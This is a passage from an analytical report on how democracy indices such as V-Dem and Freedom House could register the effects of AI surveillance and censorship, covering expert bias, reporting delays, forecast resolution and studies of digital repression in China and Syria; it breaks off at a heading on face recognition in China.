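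India's government has been one of the most prominent critics of the indices. In 2021, Freedom House downgraded India and V-Dem classified it as an electoral autocracy. The government then called Freedom House's report misleading, and the foreign minister accused the raters of hypocrisy. In 2022, Sanjeev Sanyal and Aakanksha Arora, of the prime minister's Economic Advisory Council, published a longer critique. They objected that the scores rest on the opinions of a few anonymous experts. They also found it implausible for India to score about as low as it did during the Emergency of the 1970s, when the government jailed opponents and censored the press.

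Coppedge and colleagues write that V-Dem keeps its experts anonymous because taking part can be dangerous under a repressive government, and nobody can predict which countries will become repressive. Anonymity also makes it harder for governments to influence their own ratings, which they have an incentive to do. Indian officials can use the published individual ratings to check whether one or two harsh experts caused a low score, but they can't tell from them whether the whole panel dislikes the ruling party.

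The predictions by Weitzel and colleagues give the Indian complaint some support, because V-Dem's ratings show a worse trend for India since 2000 than the observable facts imply. But most of those facts concern elections, and India's elections remain competitive. Critics of the government are more worried about pressure on journalists and civil society, which those facts hardly cover.

### Alarm about AI, and getting used to it

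All these tests concern general pessimism about democracy, but an expert without that pessimism could still overreact to news about AI. Knutsen and colleagues checked for revised answers only on the indicators in the main democracy indices. They left out the Digital Society Survey, where alarm about AI would probably affect answers most.

Suppose an expert reads that language models can now search millions of private messages for signs of dissent. The expert has learned nothing new about the government in question, but extensive monitoring now seems more plausible, so the expert chooses a lower category. Comparing countries that use AI surveillance with countries that don't would remove this error only if such news affected all countries' ratings equally. It probably doesn't, because journalists write more about the countries that use AI surveillance.

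In the following invented example, AI surveillance truly lowers the score by 0.10, and nothing else changes.

| | Countries with AI surveillance | Countries without it | Apparent effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reaction to news | −0.10 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Equal reaction everywhere | −0.20 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Stronger reaction where AI is in use | −0.30 | −0.05 | −0.25 |

In the last case the researcher would overestimate the effect two and a half times.

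Habituation would produce the opposite error. Face recognition at a railway station may alarm an expert in the year it arrives. Ten years later, when every station has it, the same expert may consider it normal and reserve "extensive" for something worse. In terms of the model, the true level of freedom falls by d, the experts' thresholds also fall by d, and their answers stay the same. New experts could speed this up, because a young researcher may never have known a city without such cameras. Alarm and habituation could also cancel each other out, so a flat score doesn't show that experts are free of either.

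V-Dem could test for both with vignettes. One could describe an imaginary country whose government monitors most political posts on social media. Half of the experts, chosen at random, would read that police officers do the monitoring, and the other half that AI does. V-Dem's question is about how much the government monitors, so both groups should give the same answer. If the group that read about AI gave lower ratings, the mention of AI would have to be the reason.

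V-Dem could then repeat the same vignettes every few years. Because the imaginary countries wouldn't change, any change in their average ratings would have to come from the experts. Some experts might remember their earlier answers and repeat them, so it would help to include others who have not seen the vignettes before.

### Experts who ask a chatbot

AI could also affect the ratings if the experts use it. Nobody would know if one of V-Dem's experts asked a chatbot what happened last year or which category to choose. Using a chatbot to check the date of a law does little harm, but copying its rating is more serious because the panel's five judges would no longer be independent.

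Suppose five experts are equally reliable, each with a typical error of 1. If their errors are independent, the typical error of their average is 1/√5, or 0.45. If they all consult the same chatbot and their errors become correlated at 0.5, it rises to

√((1 + 4 × 0.5)/5) = 0.77

V-Dem's model would not account for the chatbot, so it would treat the experts' agreement as a sign of reliability and produce an uncertainty range that is too narrow. It might also give less weight to the one expert who ignored the chatbot and called a journalist in the country.

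Chatbots could also shift experts' standards in many countries at once. If a company updates a popular model between two rounds of coding, and the new version's answers are more critical of governments, scores could fall in dozens of countries in the same year. Scores could depend on which chatbot experts use, too, since a Chinese model such as DeepSeek would probably produce lenient assessments of Chinese censorship.

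Answers copied from a chatbot would be hard to spot. *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes* tested two leading models and found that their ratings on V-Dem's questions largely match the experts' for many countries. The 2024 survey by Marquardt and colleagues did not include a question about chatbots, so it doesn't show how many experts use them. V-Dem could ask experts whether they use chatbots, then compare the answers of users and non-users on the same country. It could also check whether experts have disagreed less since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, especially on questions where they used to disagree most.

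## How late do the scores come, and can forecasts be settled on them?

Even unbiased experts can rate only what they know about, and V-Dem surveys them once a year. After a government first uses an AI system, the country's score can reflect it only once the system has affected political life, people outside the government have found out, the experts have answered the next survey, and V-Dem has published the results. These delays make it harder to use the scores to settle forecasts.

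### The publication calendars

V-Dem has published new data every spring since 2015, and always in March since 2020, according to Coppedge and colleagues. Each release adds data for the previous calendar year. Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026) says the latest Democracy Report was released on 17 March. Freedom House publishes its two ratings at different times of the year.

| Index | Period covered | Published | Wait after an event |
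|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem | January to December | March | 2½ to 14½ months |
| Freedom in the World | January to December | Early in the following year | About 2 to 14 months |
| Freedom on the Net | June to May | Autumn | About 5 to 17 months |

The shortest waits are for events at the very end of the period, and the longest are for events at its start.

V-Dem added the Digital Society Survey in its April 2019 release. Experts therefore rated online surveillance between 2000 and 2018 largely in hindsight, after journalists and researchers had uncovered much of it. They rate more recent years within months, with less evidence. If surveillance seems to level off in the newest data, that may be because nobody has exposed the newest systems yet.

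### One system, from launch to score

Suppose the police in a country start using software in January 2026 that searches private group chats for plans to protest. By September, organisers have noticed that the police always arrive first, and many give up. Journalists reveal the software in June 2027.

| Step | Date | Months since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Police switch the system on | January 2026 | – |
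| Protests become rarer | September 2026 | 8 |
| Journalists expose the system | June 2027 | 9 |
| Experts answer questions about 2027 | About January 2028 | 7 |
| V-Dem publishes the scores for 2027 | March 2028 | 2 |

The whole process takes 26 months. V-Dem publishes its scores for 2026 in March 2027, but those scores don't reflect the software because the experts don't yet know about it. Most of the delay comes from secrecy and the wait for the next survey. Publication, the last step, takes only about two months, so speeding it up would barely help.

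The Freedom in the World score could also change in early 2028. The Freedom on the Net score might take longer, because the 2027 edition covers the year to May 2027 and the journalists publish in June. Freedom House could still take the software into account in that edition, since the police were using it throughout the period. If it waited for the next edition, the score would change in autumn 2028, almost three years after the launch.

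The fall may also appear in the wrong year. Experts could lower their 2026 ratings once they learn what happened, but an expert who doesn't bother, or who isn't sure when the system started, may lower only the 2027 rating. A researcher who knew the true launch date would then find no change in the launch year and might conclude that the system had no effect. V-Dem averages ratings by days, so if an expert dated the change to 1 July 2027, the 2027 score would include only half of it. The full change would appear in the 2028 score, published in March 2029.

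AI changes much faster than this. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reports in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that the length of the tasks models can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow about 150-fold in 26 months. These are mostly software tasks, and police forces adopt new tools much more slowly than companies release them. Even so, by the time a score reflected the first version of the chat software, the police could well have replaced it with something far more capable.

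### Past scores change with every release

V-Dem recalculates its whole dataset when it adds a new year, and it gives four reasons why past scores change: experts contribute new ratings, they can correct earlier ones, some experts leave and others join, and V-Dem adds countries and extends its coverage back in time. Because the measurement model estimates everything together, new information about one country can slightly alter the scores of others.

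V-Dem warns users not to compare scores from different versions of its dataset. Suppose one release gives a country 0.60 for 2025, and the next gives it 0.57 for 2025 and 0.58 for 2026. Comparing the old 2025 score with the new 2026 score would show a fall of 0.02, although the new release shows a rise of 0.01. For an effect as small as AI's, that error of 0.03 could decide the result.

V-Dem also sometimes corrects a dataset between yearly releases. According to V-Dem's *Dataset Archive*, version 11.1 replaced version 11 after V-Dem had combined some factual variables incorrectly, and the correction changed every value of its main accountability index. It also changed 24 of the thousands of entries in Regimes of the World, which classifies each country in each year as a closed autocracy, electoral autocracy, electoral democracy or liberal democracy. Each of those 24 changes could have reversed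 the answer to a forecast question about the country concerned.

Such revisions are most likely to change the category of countries near a boundary. Nord and colleagues class the United States as an electoral democracy for 2025, the first time in over 50 years that it has not been a liberal democracy. They also mark it as possibly belonging to the higher category, given the uncertainty in the data. The next release could therefore reclassify it as a liberal democracy for 2025 without any new facts about American politics.

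### Why slow declines appear late

V-Dem uses the Episodes of Regime Transformation rules to decide which countries are autocratizing. It first looks for a fall of more than 0.01 in a single year on the Electoral Democracy Index. If such falls add up to more than 0.1 within several years, V-Dem declares an episode and dates it back to the year the decline began. The 0.1 threshold prevents V-Dem from mistaking random variation for political change, but a slow decline can go on for years before it counts as an episode.

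Suppose AI censorship lowers the freedom of expression score by 0.04 every year from 2026 in the invented democracy from the earlier example, whose electoral index starts at 0.681. The index would fall by about 0.018 a year, and its cumulative fall would pass the required total of 0.1 in 2031. V-Dem would announce the episode in March 2032 and date it back to 2026. If expression fell by only 0.02 a year, the index would fall by about 0.009 a year, which is below the minimum for a single year. V-Dem would then record no episode, even if the decline continued for 20 years and halved the expression score.

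Real declines can take just as long to qualify. Nord and colleagues list ten countries that V-Dem first identified as autocratizing in its data for 2025. The list gives the last year before each decline, so each decline began the following year.

| Country | First year of decline | Years until the 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Croatia | 2013 | 13 |
| Cambodia | 2016 | 10 |
| Togo | 2017 | 9 |
| United Kingdom | 2021 | 5 |
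| Italy | 2022 | 4 |
| Madagascar | 2023 | 3 |
| Slovakia | 2023 | 3 |
| Slovenia | 2023 | 3 |
| Kuwait | 2024 | 2 |
| United States | 2024 | 2 |

The median delay is three and a half years, but the true figure is probably higher because the list leaves out countries whose slow declines haven't yet added up to more than 0.1. None of the ten declines began in 2025. A country qualifies in its first year of decline only if it loses more than 0.1 that year, as can happen after a coup.

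V-Dem can also be late to recognise the end of an episode. Its 2025 report still listed Comoros, Tanzania and Bangladesh as autocratizing. After their scores had been low and stable for several years, the 2026 report dated the end of these episodes to 2020 for Comoros and 2021 for the other two.

The worldwide count for a recent year can therefore change long afterwards. V-Dem has raised its count for 2021 to a record 50 countries, and Nord and colleagues expect that the 44 for 2025 could rise too. The apparent drop from 50 to 44 may partly disappear once slow declines already under way become large enough to count, so it is not good evidence that AI has done little harm since 2021.

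### Forecasts that already use democracy scores

Forecasters need a result that everyone will accept, and a published score looks convenient. Several questions on forecasting websites use the indices to settle forecasts.

The simplest forecasting questions ask for an index's future value. *What will the global average Democracy Index score be for 2021?* (2021) asked forecasters on the website Metaculus to predict EIU's world average. Metaculus closed the question in December 2021 and settled it in March 2022. The 48 forecasters had predicted 5.35 out of 10, and the result was 5.28. That error of 0.07 is more than three times the 0.02 change that EIU described as a stabilisation in 2025. Forecasters can come close to the level of a world average just by assuming that little will change, so a close forecast is little evidence that they could predict an effect of AI.

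Metaculus' *How many people will be living in liberal democracies in the world* covers several years. For 2025, the median forecast was 1.09 billion people, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from 978 million to 1.27 billion. V-Dem's figure for the end of 2025 is about 600 million, far below that range. More than half of the gap arises because V-Dem no longer classifies the United States, with its 343 million people, as a liberal democracy. If the next dataset reversed that change, the figure would rise to more than 900 million.

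Even a settled result may not be final. For the first year in this question, one copy of the page shows a result of 1.05 billion and another shows 1.42 billion. The middle half of the forecasts ran from 991 million to 1.08 billion, so the forecasters did well only if the first figure is right.

Some questions use an index as only one of several tests. *Will the United States become a dictatorship by 2100?* settles as "yes" if at least two of six conditions are met before 2100. One is that Freedom House rates the country Not Free or that EIU classes it as authoritarian. Others include the suspension of Congress or the Supreme Court for more than a year. Because two conditions are required, an odd rating can't settle the question by itself, but the ratings condition still depends on at least one of the two organisations publishing comparable ratings decades from now.

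On Manifold, a website where people bet play money on forecasts, one question is whether V-Dem will still class the United States as a liberal democracy at the end of President Trump's term. In October 2025, the odds were 61%. The term ends on 20 January 2029, so a question like this should state which year's score will settle it. Trump's last full year is 2028, and the 2029 score would mostly reflect the next president's time in office.

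Forecasts can also be settled on events instead of scores. Metaculus' *U.S. Democracy Threat Index*, built with the political scientists of Bright Line Watch, uses 39 indicators in areas such as elections, civil liberties and the rule of law. Each question is about whether a specific, observable event will happen within a two-year period. According to *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the index level that forecasters expected for 2027 and 2028 peaked at 47% in late 2025 and later levelled off at 39%. Such a forecast can change within days, whereas V-Dem's first score for 2026 is due in March 2027.

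The essay also points out that the organisers chose the events in 2025 and then checked how many had happened in earlier years. They may have picked events that seemed new and alarming in 2025, such as bribery through cryptocurrencies, which would make the past look better than it was. A list of AI abuses drawn up today would have the same problem, since few governments could have committed them in 2015.

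V-Dem's *V-Forecast* describes a model that estimated a country's risk of dropping to a lower category in Regimes of the World within two years. The model averaged predictions from three machine-learning methods, which could draw on more than 400 variables for 169 countries. About 4% of countries have such a drop in any two-year period.

A second V-Dem tool divides democracy into six areas, including information and individual freedom, and forecasts large rises or falls in each. It is better suited to tracking AI's effects, because censorship could lower a country's information score without moving the country to a different category. But the published forecasts cover 2020 and 2021 and use data only up to 2019, so they can't be used to measure how generative AI has changed the risk. A researcher could still use them as a record of what past trends implied before generative AI arrived.

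### How to write a question that can be settled

A forecasting question might ask whether V-Dem's indicator of government monitoring of social media will show more monitoring in Indonesia in 2028 than in 2025. Forecasters could reasonably disagree about the result unless the question also specifies the following points.

| Point | Rule |
|---|---|
| Dataset version | Use the first full release that covers 2028, probably in March 2029, for both years |
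| Form of the indicator | Use the measurement model's estimate on its continuous scale |
| Uncertainty | Answer "yes" only if the 2028 score shows more monitoring and its 68% range doesn't overlap with the range for 2025 |
| Number of experts | Require at least four in each year |
| Corrections | Accept those that V-Dem publishes within 60 days of the release |
| Missing data | Cancel the question if V-Dem hasn't published both scores by the end of 2029 |

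V-Dem publishes each indicator in three versions: the model's continuous estimate, that estimate converted back to the original answer scale with decimals kept, and the most likely answer category. The choice of version matters because monitoring could increase clearly on the continuous scale while the country stays in the same category. Coppedge and colleagues prefer the continuous estimate for most statistical work.

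The uncertainty rule keeps a tiny change from deciding the result, but it is strict. A "no" would mean that V-Dem's data show no clear increase, which is not evidence that monitoring stayed the same. Someone who expects a small effect could instead require that at least 90% of V-Dem's simulated values show an increase.

The rule on missing data is needed because projects do stop collecting data, and if missing data counted as a "no", forecasters would partly be predicting a project's funding. V-Dem didn't update its surveys on regimes and on social exclusion for the 2025 release, and it brought back only the regimes survey in 2026. A separate survey on political indoctrination hasn't been updated since the 2022 release. Freedom on the Net has paused its coverage of 34 countries.

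A forecast question that asks whether an episode of autocratization will begin in Malaysia in 2027 would almost certainly resolve "no" in March 2028, because a decline rarely qualifies as an episode in its first year. But V-Dem might later date an episode back to 2027, in a report published in 2031. It is safer to ask whether a particular report will list Malaysia as autocratizing.

### Base rates, with and without AI

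Ten countries were new to the list in the 2026 report and eleven others left it, so the previous list must have had 45 countries. V-Dem classifies 179 countries, so 134 could have joined, and about 7.5% of them did. With no other information, a forecaster can reasonably use that rate as the chance that a given country not already on the list will join it in the next report.

However, ten is a small count that could easily have been seven or thirteen by chance, which would give a rate of 5% or 10%. The risk also differs greatly between countries. A year earlier, V-Dem had placed four of the ten on its watchlist and identified two more, Croatia and Italy, as near misses, so such countries warrant a higher probability than the rest. But the other four, including the United Kingdom and the United States, were on neither list, so a country's absence from both is only mildly reassuring.

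The 7.5% forecast is unconditional because it applies whether or not a government adopts AI surveillance. A conditional forecast gives one probability for countries that adopt it and another for those that don't. The unconditional forecast must equal the average of the two, weighted by the share of countries in each group. Suppose that 54 of the 134 countries adopt a certain kind of AI surveillance and that their risk is 10%.

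| | Countries that adopt it | Other countries | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of countries | 54 | 80 | 134 |
| Chance of joining the list | 10% | 5.8% | 7.5% |
| Expected new cases | 5.4 | 4.6 | 10 |

The adopters' risk is almost twice as high, but one report would not be enough to confirm this. With so few cases, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about five percentage points between the groups, and the true gap is only four. A researcher would need more than five years of reports to distinguish the gap from chance, even if each year provided completely new evidence. Even then, the gap would not prove that AI increased the risk, since governments that plan to become more repressive may be more eager to buy AI surveillance.

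Existing forecasts about advanced AI are harder to compare. *Five years after AGI, how much democracy will there be?* (2024), by the Metaculus user will_aldred, asks about the world five years after artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The 36 forecasters give 13%. Metaculus' *What fraction of the world's population will live in a democracy* (2021) asks about 2040 without mentioning AI, and its forecast is 52.5%. Because the questions may cover different periods, the gap between the forecasts isn't enough to conclude that forecasters expect AGI to destroy most of the world's democracies.

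But the two questions may define democracy differently. If the 13% refers to the share of people in liberal democracies, it should be compared with Metaculus' forecast that 1.15 billion people will live in them in 2032. That is also about 13% of the roughly 8.7 billion people expected by then, so the forecasters would expect AGI to have almost no effect. The 52.5% is twice V-Dem's current figure of 26% for all democracies, which suggests that those forecasters are using a broader definition. Counting India as a democracy would add more than 17 percentage points to the share.

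A conditional question also needs a clear test for whether its condition has been met. "If Indonesia adopts AI surveillance" is too vague, because it could mean a trial at one airport or a national system. The wording should include the type of system, a minimum scale, a deadline and the evidence that would count. Secret systems would still cause errors. In the example of the police who search group chats, a forecaster would have classed the country as having no AI surveillance until June 2027. Any harm the system did before then would have been counted among countries without AI surveillance, making the technology look safer than it was.

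## What have studies found about digital technology and democratic decline?

Governments monitored and censored the internet, and their opponents used it to organise, long before today's AI existed. Studies of that period provide a baseline. If AI adds something new, its effects should differ in size or kind from those of social media, mobile internet and ordinary police databases. Most of these studies measure what citizens think and do, or how governments repress them, and few use a democracy score as their outcome.

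### Digital media and citizens' attitudes

Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues (2022) collected 496 articles for *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media*, using searches that ended in September 2021. They sorted 354 findings on the ten most studied political outcomes by whether greater use of digital media was associated with something good or bad for democracy.

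| Outcome | What most findings showed |
|---|---|
| Political participation | Improvement |
| Political knowledge, variety of news people see | Improvement, but less consistently |
| Willingness to express political views | Mixed results |
| Trust in institutions | Deterioration |
| Polarisation, populism, hate, exposure to misinformation | Deterioration |
| Contact mainly with like-minded people | Deterioration, but less consistently |

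Only 24 of the articles used methods that can separate cause from correlation, such as field experiments. Their results mostly matched those of the other articles, with digital media increasing participation and knowledge but also increasing polarisation and reducing trust.

Results differed by type of government. Most of the good effects were found in emerging democracies in South America, Africa and South Asia, and most of the bad ones in Europe, the United States and, in part, Russia. This may partly reflect where researchers have looked, since the review found no causal study of political participation under authoritarian governments in Africa or the Middle East.

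Good effects are also harder to identify under an autocracy. In authoritarian parts of Asia, unrestricted internet access reduced trust in the political system. That would be worrying in a democracy, but people who stop trusting a dictatorship may be better informed about it. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues leave readers to judge such cases.

The review's main weakness is that it counts how many findings point in each direction and doesn't estimate an average effect, so a tiny effect counts as much as a large one. Some of the favourable findings may also be exaggerated. For outcomes such as participation and knowledge, 76% of the findings that showed an effect in either direction were favourable in studies that didn't share their data, compared with 58% in studies that did.

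The systematic review's conclusions have held up so far. *A Comment on "A Systematic Review of Worldwide Causal and Correlational Evidence"* (Xia, Ye and Debnath, 2025) reproduced the review's main claims, found only minor coding errors, and added 110 articles from searches up to March 2024.

However, the review excluded by design institutions and the behaviour of political leaders, which make up most of what V-Dem and Freedom House rate. Social media could make people distrust their parliament without reducing its power. Distrust and polarisation may later help a leader to weaken parliament, but these studies don't test that.

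A much larger study of a single technology shows why censorship matters. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2021) combined maps of 3G coverage with Gallup polls of 840,537 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017 to compare how approval of the government changed as 3G reached different regions. Mobile operators may expand first where the economy is growing, and growth could itself affect approval, so the study also used data on lightning. Frequent strikes damage equipment and slow the spread of 3G for reasons unrelated to politics.

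On average, 3G lowered approval of the government. The effect appeared only where the internet was uncensored, and it was stronger where the government censored newspapers and television. In the few countries with the least corruption, 3G raised approval. Guriev and colleagues conclude that 3G helped people learn about real corruption. As 3G spread in Europe, governing parties lost votes and populist opposition parties gained votes, while other opposition parties were unaffected.

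If AI makes censorship cheaper and more thorough, governments could avoid this loss of approval. A researcher who treated approval as a sign of political health would then see stability while people were losing access to information. The polls are also less reliable under repressive governments, where people may be afraid to tell an interviewer what they think.

### Internet access and changes of government

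Rød and Weidmann (2015), in *Empowering activists or autocrats?*, studied whether the internet made autocracies more democratic, using data on about 80 of them from 1993 to 2010. They first examined which governments expanded internet access fastest. In countries that scored ten points higher on Freedom House's 100-point scale of press censorship, internet use was about 0.3 percentage points higher the next year, after adjusting for wealth, population and other factors. This is a noticeable difference, because on average only about 5% of people in these countries were online. Governments that feared public opinion were apparently still willing to expand internet access, perhaps because they expected to control it.

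They then used two datasets to test whether internet use made a move towards democracy more likely. One was Polity, an older rating of political institutions, and the other recorded transitions between regimes. They found no clear effect in either.

In the Polity analysis, the estimates imply that ten percentage points more internet use could have lowered the odds of a move toward democracy by as much as 39% or raised them by as much as 39%. The study therefore rules out a dramatic effect in either direction, but not a politically important one.

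Rød and Weidmann also counted changes between 2006 and 2010, when social media was spreading. Countries with below-median internet use had 11 moves towards democracy and none away from it, while countries above the median had seven towards and eight away. The difference is large, but it rests on few cases, and the two groups also differed in wealth and many other ways.

The internet may still have affected politics without changing institutions. *From the Web to the Streets* (2017) reports that internet use made protests more likely in autocracies but not in democracies, where people could already get information fairly freely. Most protests don't bring down a government, so both findings can be right. An index of institutions such as Polity would miss most protests, and probably most of what AI does to prevent them.

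### How good are the ratings of digital repression?

Digital repression is the use of digital tools to monitor, censor, deceive or punish people for political reasons. Much of the cross-country research on it depends on V-Dem's Digital Society Survey, so the quality of the survey's ratings matters.

Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020), in *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, combined six of its questions into one index. The questions cover social media censorship, monitoring and shutdowns, internet filtering and shutdowns, and whether people use social media platforms controlled by the state. They checked how closely the six go together with a statistic called Cronbach's alpha, which depends on the number of questions, k, and the average correlation between them, r:

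α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

An alpha of 1 would mean that the questions always move together. The result was 0.943, which implies an average correlation of about 0.73.

A high alpha shows that the answers are consistent, not that they are accurate. Experts who think of a government as repressive may mark it down on all six questions without knowing much about its monitoring, and the alpha would still be high. Comparing the ratings with independent records, such as measurements of internet shutdowns, would be a better test of accuracy.

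A second check is more reassuring, because it shows that experts don't simply give every question the same answer. Frantz and colleagues made another index from four questions about what governments are able to do, such as filter the internet, whether or not they do it. When they analysed all ten questions together, the answers separated into two groups, one for repression and one for capacity. Eritrea and Tajikistan, for example, repress more than their capacity would suggest, because shutting down the internet takes little skill.

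The index measures how restricted people are online, not how sophisticated a government's methods are. North Korea had the highest average score for 2000 to 2017, while China, with far more advanced technology, ranked only eighth, below South Sudan. If AI let a government replace crude shutdowns with precise surveillance, its score could even fall, which would look like an improvement.

Better surveillance alone would also have little effect on the index. Its six questions have roughly equal weight, so a one-unit worsening on the monitoring question changes the total by about a sixth of a unit.

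### Protest, violence and the survival of autocracies

Frantz and colleagues used their index to study autocracies from 2001 to 2017. They measured digital repression one year before each outcome to reduce the risk of confusing cause and effect. In Tunisia, for example, experts' ratings of digital repression fell sharply in 2011 only because protesters had overthrown the government that year.

One study found that when a government's digital repression rose by one unit, slightly more than a typical difference between scores in the sample, the chance of any protest the following year fell by four to six percentage points. The average chance was 58%. In Cambodia, for instance, the government temporarily blocked Facebook after a disputed election in 2013, set up a "Cyber War Team" to monitor online opposition, and in 2015 gave itself more control over telecommunications companies. The number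 of protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017. But the government also used force against protesters, so the decline can't be attributed to digital repression alone.

The same problem affects the wider result. A government determined to stop protest may censor the internet, ban opposition parties and send more police onto the streets in the same year. Frantz and colleagues adjusted for population, how long the leader had held office, digital capacity and other factors, but no such list covers everything a government does to prevent protest.

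They also found that violent repression, which they measured with V-Dem's index of torture and political killings, tended to rise with digital repression. V-Dem's experts rated both, so some of the link could come from how the experts rate countries. One explanation is that the police use surveillance to identify whom to attack. In Egypt, the authorities installed software on opponents' phones that read their messages and tracked their movements, and reportedly used it to arrest at least 33 opposition figures.

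The evidence that digital repression keeps autocracies in power is much weaker. Autocracies that scored one unit higher on digital repression had a yearly risk of collapse about 1.3 percentage points lower, compared with an average risk of 3.7%. But this result was not statistically significant with two other standard methods, and when Frantz and colleagues looked at changes within each regime over time, the effect was close to zero. The association may exist because regimes that were already secure were better at digital repression.

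Even a real effect would have been hard to detect, because only 41 regimes collapsed in those 17 years. Suppose digital repression cuts the yearly risk of collapse from 3.7% to 2.7%. In a simple comparison of two equal groups, an 80% chance of detecting that difference would require about 4,900 yearly observations in each group. The sample had roughly 1,100 in total. At that rate, collecting enough data would take about 150 years. Regime collapse is important, but it is too rare to be a good outcome for judging AI's effects.

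### Surveillance and arrests in China

Studies within one country can avoid many of these problems. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2020) starts from the idea that dictators rarely know who their determined opponents are, because people hide their views. Dictators therefore spend money on services for everyone, hoping that people who are only mildly discontented won't protest. Once surveillance identifies the determined opponents, arresting them becomes cheaper.

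Xu tested this on China's Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system that reached different places at different times. The first phase connected population databases, identity checks at hotels and stations, and internet monitoring. About 40 prefectures (administrative areas that each contain several counties) had finished it by 2005, and about 280 others finished later. The second phase added street cameras in about 660 pilot counties and districts between 2008 and 2012. Xu compared how outcomes changed in places with and without a finished system.

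| Outcome | Phase | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Local spending on public security | First | 3.6% to 11.6% higher |
| Political prisoners per county per year | Second | 0.08 to 0.10 more, against an average of 0.13 |
| Hospital beds | Second | 2.4% lower |
| Grain production | Second | 4.7% lower |

The lower figures for hospital beds and grain mean slower growth, not necessarily a fall. Xu found no clear effect on the number of welfare centres or school pupils, so the evidence is stronger for more arrests than for worse public services. Grain is also an odd measure of what a government does for its people, and counties chosen for city cameras might have been losing farmland to new buildings anyway.

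The main threat to the findings on arrests is that local governments may buy surveillance because they expect trouble. Chinese localities tend to spend more on it after many protests. Xu reports that security spending and arrests followed similar trends in both groups before the systems were finished, and that past arrests did not predict which counties became camera pilots. This makes the study more convincing than a comparison of whole countries. But the data include only political prisoners whom outsiders know about, and China later added face recognition to some of the cameras, so the last few years of data may include some effect of AI.

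The number of political prisoners almost doubled, but from a very low level. The increase was an estimated 60 or so recorded prisoners a year across all 660 pilot areas, in a country of well over a billion people. The real number is surely higher, but it would have to be far higher to change a national V-Dem score.

The effect may also be temporary. By 2017 the pilot counties had no more political prisoners than the others. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most dissidents, or that people had learned to hide. In *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, Chen and Zhan argue that surveillance in China also makes ordinary people follow rules more closely, but the effect fades as they get used to it and reconsider the risk of getting caught. An analyst who compared only the first and last years could miss both effects.

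### Internet access and killings in Syria

Gohdes (2020), in *Repression Technology*, studied how the Syrian government controlled internet access during the country's civil war. The government could switch access on or off in different parts of the country. Leaving it on let the security services spy on the opposition, but also let the opposition communicate. Gohdes sorted records of tens of thousands of killings by whether the government appeared to have chosen the victims individually. The share of killings that appeared targeted in this way was higher where people had internet access than where the government restricted it.

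An earlier study by Gohdes compared daily killings with nationwide internet outages between March 2011 and September 2013. EFF, an American digital rights organisation, reports that killings by the government rose just before and during the outages. This suggests that the government used shutdowns to support its attacks.

Records of killings may depend on internet access. If witnesses can send more details when they are online, a killing is more likely to look targeted. An outage may also hide some deaths, in which case killings rose more during shutdowns than the records show. Syria is also an extreme case, although Gohdes notes in *Repression in the Digital Age* (2024) that Iran's internet is similarly centralised, which makes it easier for a government to control access.

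### Which scores should move?

The studies of China and Syria both suggest that better information lets a government choose its victims more precisely. This affects the answers to V-Dem's questions in different ways.

| Question | Likely change as surveillance improves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Social media monitoring | Worse | The government collects more information |
| Arrests for political posts | Worse at first, then perhaps better | Police find critics, who later hide or fall silent |
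| Internet shutdowns | Perhaps better | A shutdown also cuts off the police's source of information |
| Political killings | Unclear | Targeted killings may replace indiscriminate ones |

The last two could easily mislead a researcher. If a government kills 50 carefully chosen organisers instead of 500 people in rebellious districts, V-Dem's experts may reasonably give it a better score because it has killed fewer people, even though the opposition has lost the people it most needed.

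Combining questions into one index can completely hide a government's switch from one kind of repression to another. Suppose monitoring worsens by one unit, while shutdowns of the internet and of social media each ease by half a unit. In an index like that of Frantz and colleagues, which gives its questions roughly equal weight, these changes cancel out.

Xu expects preventive arrests to reduce the need for violent crackdowns, whereas Frantz and colleagues found that torture and killings rose along with digital repression. Both could be true, since police who identify an organiser may torture that person and then face fewer protests. Studies should therefore test AI's effects on arrests, torture, killings and protests separately.

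### Newer data and the comparison with AI

*Digital Repression Index (updated 2024 data)* (Feldstein, 2025) extends the data to democracies and to later years, covering 2005 to 2024. Like Frantz and colleagues' index, it scores repression and capacity separately. It is built from V-Dem questions, so agreement between the two indices would not be independent confirmation. But it adds seven years in which to look for effects, including the first two after ChatGPT's release.

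*Digital Authoritarianism* combines the survey with a digital repression index to compare types of government over time, and argues that elected governments also adopt these practices under certain conditions. Ogden and Hagen (2023), in *Digital Repression*, describe an example from Greece, where the intelligence service monitored a financial journalist in 2020 and, it later emerged, also wiretapped the leader of an opposition party. The journalist found out only in 2022. This case supports the older finding that digital repression is not confined to dictatorships, but it does not show whether such repression weakens democracy as a whole.

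Access to technology doesn't determine how a government uses it. Daminov compared 83 non-democratic regimes using Feldstein's 2021 data and notes that some technologically advanced autocracies seldom use covert repression, while some much less advanced ones use a lot of it. Researchers therefore can't assume that a government with better AI will be more repressive.

The older findings matter most to research on AI because they show an existing trend that comparisons need to account for. Frantz and colleagues found that average digital repression rose in both democracies and autocracies between 2000 and 2017. Any increase since then could simply be a continuation of that trend, unless repression rose faster or took a different form in the countries that adopted AI.

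The comparison countries also need ordinary digital surveillance. Suppose political arrests double after a government installs databases, cameras and face recognition together. The face recognition might have added nothing, because Xu found that arrests almost doubled with a system that mostly predated it. To measure the effect of AI, a researcher would have to compare places that added it to their existing databases and cameras with places that had the same equipment but didn't add AI.

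## What have studies found about AI surveillance and political control?

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to that comparison. It used police purchases in China to test whether face recognition reduces unrest, separately from the cameras that supply its images. Other researchers have studied the technology abroad, but they have to compare whole countries and often can't separate AI from ordinary telecommunications equipment.

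### Face recognition and unrest in China

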